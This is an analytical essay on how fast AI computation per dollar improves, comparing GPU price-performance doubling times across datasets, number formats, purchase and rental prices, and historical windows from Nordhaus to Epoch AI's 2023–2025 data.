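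The first two years of data may account for much of that gap. Bergal excluded GPUs from before late 2007 because she thought missing data caused the steep fall in her earliest prices. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu started in 2006. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the growth rate in the Epoch data as 26% a year, which corresponds to the best-value GPUs, and suggest that about 20% would be more realistic without the rapid progress before 2008. Growth of 20% a year is a doubling every 3.8 years, the same as Bergal's launch-price rate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not show how they arrived at 20%, so this explanation is plausible but still needs to be checked by refitting the data.

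None of these groups has a central estimate of 3.5 years. That doubling time falls between the two measurements for the best-value GPUs in FP32, and just inside the upper limit of Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's interval for those GPUs. It is also within the range that AI Impacts reported in 2017 for the cheapest FP32 hardware, a factor of ten every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every 3.0 to 4.8 years. To justify 3.5 years from launch prices, a forecaster would have to choose FP32, follow the best value instead of the average, and probably leave out 2006 and 2007.

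The critique of Cotra's report cited Median Group's work for the 3.5-year figure, but that work supports the figure less than it once seemed to. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu list the group's 2018 estimate for GPUs as 1.5 years. They also mention that they found problems in the group's estimates, which the group then corrected, but they do not describe the problems. Bergal's study is a better-documented source for a slow FP32 trend.

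### GPUs used in machine learning

The GPUs that AI researchers actually used seem the most relevant group for AI forecasts. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu identified 42 GPU models in 75 papers that introduced milestone AI models, and 26 of those GPUs were also in their dataset. Price-performance in this group doubled every 2.07 years.

Epoch AI revisited the question in *Trends in machine learning hardware* in November 2023. Its dataset contained 47 chips commonly used in machine learning and released between 2010 and 2023, 33 of which had enough information to estimate FP32 price-performance. The doubling time was 2.1 years, with 90% of resampled estimates between 1.6 and 2.91 years. For GPUs in general, it was 2.5 years.

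The two studies agree closely, but the second is only a partial check on the first because both used Sun and colleagues' data for GPUs in general and chose their machine-learning chips from the hardware used for well-known models. The second study added newer chips and a way to include chips without a launch price. Google rented out its tensor processing units instead of selling them, so Epoch AI took the July 2023 rental price and subtracted an assumed profit margin of 40%. An old chip's estimated price therefore reflects what Google charged in 2023. If Google charged more when the chip was new, the estimate would make it look like better value than it originally was, and the study would understate the rate of progress.

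A faster rate in this group does not necessarily mean that chips for machine learning improved faster. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu observed that the older GPUs in the group offered average value for their time, while the newest were among the best. They suggested that laboratories had started to spend more on top GPUs. If so, the trend line combines progress in hardware with a change in what researchers bought. That change would not have to be large to explain the faster rate. Over ten years, a doubling time of 2.07 years gives only 1.7 times as much improvement as one of 2.46 years, so a move from average GPUs to ones with 1.7 times the value would produce the whole difference.

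A laboratory can switch to the best GPUs only once. After that, its price-performance can improve only as fast as theirs, which doubled every 2.95 years in the same dataset. This is a good reason not to extend the 2.07-year doubling time over several decades. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu thought 2.5 years was a more reliable estimate of the underlying rate, partly because the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

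Each chip model also counts once in the machine-learning group, whether researchers bought a few hundred or a million. The group includes both the graphics cards that many researchers used in the 2010s, which anyone could buy at the listed price, and the data-centre chips that developers of today's largest models buy in bulk. A trend line that begins with graphics cards and ends with data-centre chips therefore partly measures the price difference between the two markets.

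Ranking these chips by FP32 performance per dollar at launch can badly misjudge their value for AI. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the best chip by this measure was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, at about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar over two years of use at full speed. An H100 at $30,000 provides about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ on the same basis, one-thirtieth as much, yet AI companies bought H100s in enormous numbers. An H100 is about 15 times faster at 16-bit matrix arithmetic, which matters more for training, than at FP32. Large training runs also need more memory and much faster links between chips than a gaming card provides.

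Hadshar compared Cotra's revised level for 2025 with 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a figure that comes from the gaming card. This figure assumes a consumer card running at full FP32 speed, while Cotra's is for the computation that a large AI developer could actually obtain, so the comparison is poor evidence that Cotra's revised level was too low.

Launch prices can be hard to find for the chips that AI companies buy. Nvidia usually publishes no retail price for its top data-centre GPUs because large customers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to exclude about a third of their GPUs from their price analysis because reliable prices weren't available. Even a published price partly reflects demand and competition, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out, so it can change even if the cost of making the chip doesn't.

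Like utilisation and working life, a discount affects the doubling time only if it changes over time. If large buyers paid the full launch price at the start of a decade and half of it at the end, their computation per dollar would grow by an extra 0.03 orders of magnitude a year, almost the whole difference between the two candidate rates. A true launch-price doubling time of 3.5 years would become about 2.6 years for those buyers. A shortage that raised prices above their launch level could lengthen the doubling time instead.

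## How number formats and prices paid change the measured rate

Between 2007 and 2025, operations per dollar on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled about every 2.0 years in 16-bit arithmetic, every 2.5 years in 32-bit arithmetic and every 3.5 years in 64-bit arithmetic, according to growth rates from Del Sozzo and colleagues. A forecaster could therefore find either the 2.5-year or the 3.5-year rate in one manufacturer's record, depending on the number format. The measured rate also depends on which price is used. Companies that design their own chips, buy them from Nvidia or rent them by the hour pay very different amounts for the same operation, and these amounts do not always rise and fall together.

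### What counts as one operation

An addition or multiplication counts as one FLOP however many bits the numbers have. An FP16 number takes up half the memory of an FP32 number, and the circuits that multiply it are smaller, so designers can fit more of them on a chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the usual rule that halving the number of bits doubles the speed. Going from 32 to 64 bits reduces the speed by much more than this rule implies, a factor of 16 or more, because AI rarely needs such precision and Nvidia gives 64-bit circuits little space on the chip.

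The measured rate also depends on the type of circuit. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. The first-generation tensor cores that Nvidia introduced in 2017 each multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third, which comes to 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle. These operations count as FLOP like any others, but a program can use tensor cores only for matrix arithmetic.

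The table shows how far apart the resulting trends are, using peak speeds from an Epoch AI dataset in trillions of operations per second. TF32 is a 19-bit format that tensor cores can use in place of FP32.

| GPU | Release | FP32, ordinary cores | TF32, tensor cores | FP16, tensor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | – | 120 |
| A100 | 2020 | 19 | 160 | 310 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 490 | 990 |
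| B200 | 2024 | 62 | 1,100 | 2,200 |

From the V100 to the B200, ordinary FP32 speed doubled every 3.5 years and 16-bit tensor speed every 1.6 years. FP32 speed fell slightly between the last two chips. Comparing the V100's FP32 speed with the B200's 16-bit tensor speed would give a doubling time of less than a year.

Researchers disagree about whether to combine ordinary and tensor speeds in one series. Epoch AI separates them, except that it lists the B200's 16-bit tensor speed among the ordinary speeds. It finds that 16-bit performance grew by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to tensor cores as soon as a chip has them and find growth of 62% a year. They argue that the two kinds of core share the same space on the chip, so a designer can remove one to add more of the other. Epoch AI also covers about 170 devices from many makers, which gives rarely used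 chips more weight.

Pooling number formats better describes what AI developers gained, because they did move their work to tensor cores. But they can make that move only once, so the pooled rate is a riskier basis for extrapolation.

### One-off gains and repeatable ones

Before 2016, the shortest floating-point format that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs supported in hardware had 32 bits. Nvidia added a 16-bit format that year and a 4-bit format in 2024. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings in eight years. If each halving doubled the speed, shorter formats alone contributed 0.375 doublings a year, close to the 0.4 a year implied by a 2.5-year doubling time. Each halving reduces accuracy, and two more would leave a single bit, so this source of growth cannot continue for long at the same pace.

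"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is a trend that includes such gains. A version that Nvidia presented in 2024 claims a thousandfold improvement in eight years, or about ten doublings, from 19 trillion operations per second in FP16 on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion in FP4 on the B200. The second figure also assumes that the chip can skip zeros in the data. Three of the ten doublings come from changing what counts as an operation, two from going from 16 to 4 bits and one from skipping zeros. The other seven amount to a factor of about 130. Tensor cores contributed at least two of them, since on the V100 they were about four times as fast as ordinary cores in the same format. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Huang's law implies growth of 138% a year, and they reject it as a guide to the future because formats cannot keep shrinking.

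The paper's own 16-bit series has a milder version of the problem. Chips from before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the series uses their FP32 speed. Its growth therefore includes the switch to 16 bits and the arrival of tensor cores, which together made the V100 about eight times as fast in FP16 as in FP32. Operations per dollar in this series doubled nearly nine times over 18 years, or once every 2.0 years. Without the three doublings from that eightfold increase, the doubling time would be about 3 years.

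That correction is rough and could be too large or too small. Without tensor cores, designers would have used the space for something else, so subtracting the whole step removes too much. But the step kept growing after 2017. The B200 is about 35 times as fast in 16-bit tensor arithmetic as in ordinary FP32, and the correction removes only a factor of eight.

Another approach is to multiply the number of operations by their length. US export rules do this with a measure called Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

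TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bits per number

An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second in FP16. Its total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers, is about 15,800. In FP8 it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. TPP therefore doesn't rise when a chip gains speed only by using shorter numbers.

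TPP has two weaknesses as a measure of progress. A developer whose model trains equally well in FP8 gets twice as much useful work from the H100 as in FP16, but the chip's TPP is the same in both formats. TPP also depends on the format when halving the number of bits more than doubles the speed. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, is about 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so its TPP is about 1.5 times as high in FP4 as in FP8 or FP16, although only users of 4-bit arithmetic benefit.

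### Eighteen years of Nvidia data-centre GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted a log-linear trend to each characteristic of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, from the first in 2007 to the B300. FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years, but launch prices doubled every 5.03 years, so operations per dollar grew more slowly than speed. Subtracting the growth rate of price from that of speed gives 1 ÷ 1.43 − 1 ÷ 5.03 = 0.50 doublings a year in FP16 operations per dollar, or one every 2.0 years.

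The paper also fits trends directly to speed divided by price. These direct estimates are preferable where available because they use only the 68 GPUs with a known price, while subtracting the price trend from the speed trend combines a speed trend for all 102 GPUs with a price trend for those 68. The two methods give nearly the same results. The table's third column is calculated from the paper's separate speed and price trends, and the fourth converts the paper's direct estimates into doubling times.

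| Format | Speed doubles every | Operations per dollar, by subtraction | Operations per dollar, fitted directly | With 2.5% inflation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1.43 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 1.9 years |
| FP32 | 1.67 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 2.3 years |
| FP64, GPUs with many 64-bit cores | 2.05 years | 3.5 years | – | 3.1 years |
| FP64, GPUs with few 64-bit cores | 3.79 years | 15 years | 14 years | 10 years |

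Prices are in release-year dollars. The last column adjusts for inflation, assumed to be a round 2.5% a year. In constant dollars, which most of the older studies used, the 64-bit doubling time is closer to 3 years than to 3.5.

Both matches with the candidate rates are less meaningful than they look. The 2.5-year figure for FP32 almost equals the 2.46 years that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found in 2022, but they used ordinary FP32 speeds, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues use TF32 tensor speeds from 2020 on. The 3.5-year figure is for the 64-bit format, which AI training rarely uses. Nvidia has been giving that format less chip space, and its speed has fallen since the H100, so this trend reflects Nvidia's priorities more than the cost of AI computation.

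Counting the speed that chips reach when they can skip zeros shortens the FP16 doubling time to 1.7 years. Looking only at the fastest GPU of each year lengthens it slightly. Those GPUs improved faster than the rest, but their launch prices rose by 23% a year, compared with 15% for the whole range, so their operations per dollar grew two to three percentage points less per year.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

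A data sheet gives the speed of the arithmetic circuits when they always have numbers to work on. Those numbers come from separate memory chips, and a simple formula describes the limit that this imposes:

achievable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that reaches the processor each second. It limits the speed of programs that perform few operations on each byte they fetch. Faster arithmetic circuits speed up only programs that perform many operations per byte.

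GPU arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory size and bandwidth. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, memory size doubled every 3.29 years and bandwidth every 3.41 years, even though Nvidia adopted much faster high-bandwidth memory in 2016. The first data-centre GPU, from 2007, had to perform about 4.5 operations per byte of memory traffic to keep its arithmetic units fully used, while recent top GPUs need up to 300 in FP16.

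Memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8% a year, doubling every 9 years. The cost of a job limited entirely by memory bandwidth would have fallen at that pace, far more slowly than at either candidate rate. Many jobs are limited partly by arithmetic and partly by memory. Suppose a program starts out spending half its time limited by each. After ten years of these trends, a dollar buys about 31 times as much arithmetic but only 2.1 times as much bandwidth. The program does only 4 times as much work per dollar, a doubling every 5 years, because it now spends nearly all of its time waiting for memory.

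Real programs do better than this example because developers rewrite them to reuse data already on the chip. Shorter formats also help, since the same bandwidth carries twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones, a gain that TPP leaves out.

Links between chips also limit large training runs, which spread a model over thousands of GPUs. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with the 2022 export rules. It is essentially an H100 with slower links. Both chips have the same peak speed in 16-bit tensor arithmetic, so at equal prices they would deliver the same peak operations per dollar, but an unmodified program that depends on fast links would run more slowly on the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s and recovered some of the lost speed by reorganising how its software moved data.

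Peak speeds also assume a clock rate that the chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats. If these limits reduced utilisation from 50% to 35% over ten years, a measured doubling time of 2.5 years would be about 2.9 years when based on work actually done.

### From the cost of a chip to an hour of its use

The price of a chip depends on who pays for it. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay a manufacturing partner a procurement price to produce them. Most other developers buy from Nvidia at a purchase price that includes Nvidia's profit. Those who rent chips also cover the owner's other costs and profit.

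Epoch AI puts the H100's purchase price in 2025 at $26,000, or 74 cents an hour over four years of constant use. That is less than half the $1.70 an hour that a one-year rental contract cost in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

Servers account for some of the difference. The DGX H100 server that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed at $349,000 costs about $43,600 for each of its eight chips, well above the price of the chip alone. Electricity for the chip costs less. A B300 rated at 1,100 watts uses about 9,600 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost just under $1,000 at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the most expensive GPU in the Nvidia study launched at $55,000.

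The purchase-price chart by Giattino and colleagues omits electricity. This probably makes progress look slightly slower than it was, because operations per watt grew faster than operations per dollar. Omitting servers could bias the result either way.

A fall in the seller's profit margin can look like technical progress. If a chip costs c to make and profit is a share m of the price, the buyer pays c ÷ (1 − m). For example, a fall in the margin from 75% to 50% would cut the price from 4c to 2c and double operations per dollar with no change to the chip. This would look like 2.5 or 3.5 years of progress, depending on the doubling time used, but the gain could not recur indefinitely. A rising margin would make progress look smaller than it was.

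### The chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI avoids several problems of launch-price studies by counting chips according to how many companies bought. For each quarter it calculates

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

where each sum runs over 24 models of AI chip. Prices are estimates of what buyers paid for the chip or module, in constant 2025 dollars. A model on which companies spent $30 billion therefore has thirty times the influence of one on which they spent $1 billion.

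Hardware efficiency rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to about 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. A log-linear fit gives growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which excludes both 2.5 and 3.5 years.

Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to the H100 and its close relative, the H200. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. By the last quarter of 2025, two Blackwell models, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 79% of spending. This uneven growth affects the fitted rate. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a doubling time of 2.1 years, longer than the fitted one. The record is also short for establishing any trend, covering three years and a single change of generation.

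Number format affects this series even though it uses TPP. Epoch AI reports that a GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016. That figure fits the GB300's speed in FP4, where its TPP is about 1.5 times as high as in FP16. In FP16 the ratio would be closer to 130. Recalculating the quarterly averages with the GB300 at its 16-bit speed lowers growth to about 40% a year, a doubling every 2.1 years, which is close to what Del Sozzo and colleagues found for FP16 over a much longer period. A developer who trains in 16-bit arithmetic should therefore use a doubling time of about two years from this dataset instead of 1.7.

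Epoch AI also warns that it prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay and Google's and Amazon's near cost, which makes Google's and Amazon's look like better value than they would be for an outside buyer. This is part of the reason Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300 in late 2025. But the difference in pricing has little effect on the trend. The same fit to only the five Nvidia product lines in Epoch AI's table gives growth of about 48% a year. Mixing the two kinds of price raises the level of the curve, while the growth comes from Blackwell.

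The series is also limited by its use of peak speeds and mostly fixed prices. Apart from the H100 and H200, each chip keeps the same price before inflation in every quarter, so later discounts and shortages do not appear. The H100's estimated price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Together with inflation, this raised its performance per constant dollar by 25%, with no change in the specifications used.

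### Rental and memory prices in 2026

Computation became cheaper for chip buyers until the end of 2025, but more expensive for renters in 2026. Epoch AI's series ends before rental prices rose.

The contract price of an H100 rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. The firm sells this kind of data and helps arrange rentals, but its contract index has an advantage over lists of posted prices because most rental business is done through contracts of six months or more with private terms. It also reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, so their cost per operation on that chip had not fallen.

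SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to the price of memory and to demand for running AI models, especially agents that work through many steps. Contract prices for LPDDR5, a common type of memory, were heading for about four times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026, and those for DDR5, another common type, for about five times. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of components, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned purchases, which kept new capacity off the market. A doubling time based on chip prices would miss these increases, because they affect the price of the rest of the server.

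Chip rents rose enough between January and August 2026 that customers paid roughly a quarter more per operation, even if they switched from the H100 to the B200. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), reports the rents from the data firm Silicon Data. The H100 rose from just under $2 an hour to nearly $3, and the B200 from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. At peak 16-bit speed, the H100 gave the most operations per dollar in January, about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, and the B200 gave the most in August, about 1.4 × 10¹⁸.

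Prices kept rising in the autumn. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its list prices on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Dividing the peak 16-bit speeds in Epoch AI's dataset by these prices gives the following ratios.

| GPU | Price per hour before | Price per hour after | Peak FP16 operations per dollar before | Peak FP16 operations per dollar after |
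|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 9.3 × 10¹⁷ | 7.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 7.9 × 10¹⁷ | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 9.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ |

After the increase, a customer who rented the B300 got about as many 16-bit operations per dollar as an H100 had provided in September. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but costs 20% more because customers also pay for its larger and faster memory. The B300 is much better value for customers who can use FP4, its shortest format. It performs about 14,000 trillion operations a second in FP4, seven times the H100's speed in FP8, for about twice the price.

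Other sources agree that rents rose in 2026 but not on how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and data from Ornn, gives increases since January of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. A second iXBT report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), cites the same data but gives 143%, 111% and 54%. It adds that H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter, when SemiAnalysis' contract index was already rising.

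Changes in what providers offer make prices harder to compare over longer periods. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted prices at 75 providers. The median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The median for newer chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but the listings change from month to month, so part of that increase may come from more expensive models entering the group.

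The level of rental prices is even harder to establish. In mid-October 2026, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions and $3.53 in the median advertisement, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's cloud business listed prices of $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time and $6.88 on demand. The highest of these prices is 2.5 times the lowest, which equals more than three years of progress at a 2.5-year doubling time. A trend that begins with one kind of rental price and ends with another could be wrong by that much.

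A shortage of this kind is poor evidence about the long-run rate. The rent increase of almost 40% reported by SemiAnalysis cancels about 1.2 years of progress at a doubling time of 2.5 years, or 1.6 years at 3.5, but the loss would disappear if supply caught up and rents fell back. Meanwhile, owners may get more operations from each chip for its purchase price, because high rents make it worthwhile to keep old chips running.

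## Which years of computing history to extrapolate from

Since 1940, computation per dollar has doubled about every 1.6 years by the usual long-run measures, much faster than either candidate rate. But in 2017, the research group AI Impacts found that computation per dollar on the cheapest GPUs was doubling only every 3.0 to 4.8 years. Extrapolating from the long record instead of recent years therefore changes the doubling time by a factor of two or three, which is more than the difference between 2.5 and 3.5 years.

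### The record since 1940

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the best-known long series. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), he found that computing improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, then by 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling every 1.6 years. His revised study, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), covered 253 devices and methods, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006.

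No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several. He used addition time for the earliest machines, formulas based on memory and calculation time for computers up to about 1975, and benchmark programs after that. To check that linking the tests had not distorted his index, he had an ordinary PC do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By this measure, the PC was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as fast as a person, compared with 4.1 × 10¹¹ on his index. He priced whole computers, including disks and cases, so his series differs from those in studies that divide a chip's speed by its launch price.

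Koh and Magee published another long series in 2006. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, 2014) extended it with processor data from hardware websites. The series measures millions of instructions per second (MIPS) per inflation-adjusted dollar. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), it rose by 14.2 orders of magnitude from 1940 to 2014, doubling about every 1.6 years. From 2000 to 2014 it rose by 3.5 orders of magnitude, doubling every 1.2 years.

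The agreement between the two series is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of Nordhaus's 2001 data and most of Koh and Magee's came from the same collection by the roboticist Hans Moravec. AI Impacts also noticed that Muehlhauser and Rieber's series seems to contain only ordinary processors (CPUs) and to fall sharply in its last few years, a fall that an average for 2000 to 2014 hides.

The doubling time also depends on whether performance is measured in instructions or FLOPs. Sandberg and Bostrom measured both in 2008, and AI Impacts reports a tenfold gain every 5.6 years in MIPS per dollar (a doubling time of 1.7 years) but only every 7.7 years in FLOP/s per dollar (2.3 years, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 2.8). The long record in FLOP/s per dollar, the unit that AI forecasts use, therefore supports a doubling time close to Cotra's 2.5 years. The often-cited 1.6 years is the doubling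 time of a quantity other than FLOP/s per dollar.

### The slower rate that AI Impacts found in 2017

To check whether the long trend still held, AI Impacts collected launch prices and peak FP32 speeds for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi chips, mostly from Wikipedia. The cheapest hardware had improved by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten, which gives the range of 10 to 16 years per factor of ten. The range was read off a chart and has no confidence interval.

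A second dataset came from Passmark, a website that publishes benchmark results and prices. AI Impacts used archived copies of its list of best-value GPUs, which record market prices at the time and measured rather than theoretical peak performance. The cheapest entries were erratic, so AI Impacts tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50. Value for money doubled every 3.7 years, with no sign of slowing by early 2017. A 3.5-year doubling time is close to this result and falls inside the wider range from the Wikipedia data.

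Katja Grace, who wrote up the finding in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* (Grace, 2017), was cautious about it. She pointed out that noise could easily hide half an order of magnitude of progress, whereas a trend covering ten or fifteen orders of magnitude would still be visible even with very inaccurate data points. The work also involved many conflicting figures. AI Impacts warned that it had searched for mistakes mainly when a result looked unbelievable, so any remaining errors probably favoured believable results.

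GPU prices were often much lower than older trends predicted, even though progress now seemed slower. Grace suggested that this might be because the metrics didn't match or because a period of faster growth had gone unnoticed. The move from CPUs to GPUs could be such a period. AI Impacts found GPUs substantially cheaper per operation, and a GPU-only series leaves out any gain from switching.

The 2017 data show a steady rate of progress from 2011 to 2017. That rate looks slow only in comparison with older series, and how slow depends on the series chosen. AI Impacts compared its Passmark result with a factor of ten every four years, a doubling time of 1.2 years, which makes the Passmark rate three times slower. Compared with Sandberg and Bostrom's doubling time of 2.3 years for FLOP/s per dollar, it is only 1.6 times slower.

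### How the choice of years changes the answer

Nordhaus's 2007 study shows how much the growth rate depends on the period chosen, even within a single series. He fitted a line whose slope could change in 1945 and every ten years after that, and reported a growth rate for each segment. Combining those segments gives the following averages.

| Period | Average doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1850–2005 | 3.8 years |
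| 1900–2005 | 2.6 years |
| 1945–2005 | 1.5 years |
| 1945–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1985 | 2.4 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–2005 | 1.0 year |

Starting in 1900 or 1850 instead of 1945 gives doubling times of about 2.5 and 3.5 years. These are of little use for forecasting, because they average the progress of electronic computers with decades in which mechanical calculators hardly improved.

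Extrapolating from recent history would have produced poor forecasts in this series too. In 1965, extending the rate of the previous 20 years would have predicted a 6,400-fold gain by 1985, but the actual gain was about 330-fold. In 1985, the same method would have predicted another 330-fold gain by 2005, but the actual gain was about 740,000-fold. A forecast made in 1985 from the whole record since 1945 would have been closer, but still too low by a factor of about 500. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s or date it precisely. The acceleration after 1985 is much clearer in his data.

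Short windows have a further problem, which is random error. For a log-linear fit with evenly spaced observations,

standard error of the slope ≈ 3.5 × σ ÷ (L × √n)

where σ is the typical distance of an observation from the line, L is the length of the window in years and n is the number of independent observations. Suppose the true doubling time is 2.5 years, each year supplies one independent observation, and observations typically miss the line by a factor of 1.5. The 95% interval then runs from 1.3 to 27 years for a five-year window, from 1.9 to 3.7 for a ten-year window and from 2.1 to 3.0 for a fifteen-year window. On these assumptions, it takes more than ten years of data to rule out 3.5 years.

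Product cycles make estimates from short periods even less reliable, because chips from the same generation tend to fall above or below the trend line together. A three-year window may contain only one new generation, as did the period from 2023 to 2025, when operations per dollar doubled every 1.7 years. Benchmarks can also disagree over short periods. Nordhaus compared two on the same 30 computers over 11 months, and they implied doubling times of 1.8 and 2.9 years. Over the ten years from 1992 to 2002, one of these benchmarks and his own index agreed more closely, giving 1.3 and 1.1 years.

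A longer window reduces random error only if the underlying rate stays the same. If the rate changes, the fit gives a precise estimate of an average that may not match any period. For example, the 2.6-year figure for 1900 to 2005 matches none of the segments it combines. Within one technology, the start date can matter much less. When AI Impacts moved the start of its GPU launch-price series from 2007 to 2011, the doubling time changed only from 3.8 to 4.1 years.

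Choosing the window after looking at the data is a separate source of error. If an analyst tries ten start dates and reports the one with the sharpest slowdown, the usual confidence interval is too narrow because it doesn't account for the search. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, quote a warning that one can tell almost any story by selecting segments of the data after seeing it. Using an algorithm to find the break removes the analyst's preferences, but the interval is still too narrow because the algorithm also searches many dates. It is safer to choose the date from engineering knowledge.

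### The case for each period

A fifty-year forecast will probably include at least one change of technology. The century-long record contains several, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to microprocessors, so its average includes the gains from switching, which a series limited to GPUs cannot include. This is the best argument for giving the older trend some weight, as Cotra did.

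People who cite the whole century usually mean the years since about 1940. Nordhaus's statistical test placed the break in the trend at 1944. In his fitted series, the cost of computation fell by less than 1% a year before then, even though mechanical calculators improved and became common. Starting in the 1940s leaves out this long period when new machines did not produce rapid growth. The historical record is therefore no guarantee that a replacement will be ready when progress in silicon slows.

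A forecaster has good reason to extrapolate only from the years since about 2004. Until then, manufacturers made processors faster by raising the clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second. Overheating then prevented further increases, so manufacturers began adding cores instead.

Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 using CPU benchmarks and release prices. It also analysed the 470 GPUs from Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, published by Epoch AI. Coyle and Hampton allowed the slope of the CPU trend to change in 2005 and 2015, and that of the GPU trend to change in 2015. Their rates convert to these doubling times.

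| Period | CPUs, average of four benchmarks | GPUs, FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | – |
| 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 3.7 years (to 2021) |

The paper's percentage rates come from base-10 logarithms, so its figure of about 8% a year for GPUs after 2015 corresponds to a 17% annual fall in price. According to the abstract, progress slowed only from the mid-2010s, but in the paper's results the rate for CPUs more than halves after 2005.

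The 21-year figure overstates the slowdown because one of the four benchmarks shows costs rising after 2015. The benchmark closest to AI, which measures floating-point work with many tasks at once, had a doubling time of 7.2 years. CPU progress did slow, but the GPU column shows that hardware suited to parallel arithmetic kept improving quickly for at least another decade. The clock-speed stall is therefore a good reason to distrust older CPU trends, but not to assume slow progress in AI chips.

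The GPU years cover the type of hardware that most AI developers use, and there are enough of them to give a reasonably narrow estimate. Using them also avoids arbitrary choices about how to combine GPUs with CPUs. When Coyle and Hampton built a combined index, they had to guess how fast the GPU share of computing had grown from 1% in 2006. Assuming growth of 10% a year gave a doubling time of 16 years after 2015, while assuming 30% gave 3.6 years. GPUs make up so much of AI computing that the slow CPU trend should count for little.

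Coyle and Hampton's result suggests that the 2.5-year average doubling time combines a faster period with a slower one. The 95% interval for the later period is 2.7 to 6.0 years, which excludes 2.5 and includes 3.5. This is the best statistical support for the slower rate, but it depends on FP32 (32-bit) performance. From 2016, Nvidia devoted more of its chips to 16-bit and matrix arithmetic, so part of the apparent slowdown may reflect a change in what the chips were designed to do. Coyle and Hampton also chose 2015 mainly to space the bends in their trend line evenly, so the data do not show that progress slowed in that year.

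**The years of AI-specific chips.** Companies now design chips for neural networks and spend far more on them than they did when GPUs were mainly for games. If that investment has permanently raised the rate of progress, forecasts based on data from 2008 or 2012 will underestimate future progress. The recent doubling times of about 1.7 to 2.0 years fit this view.

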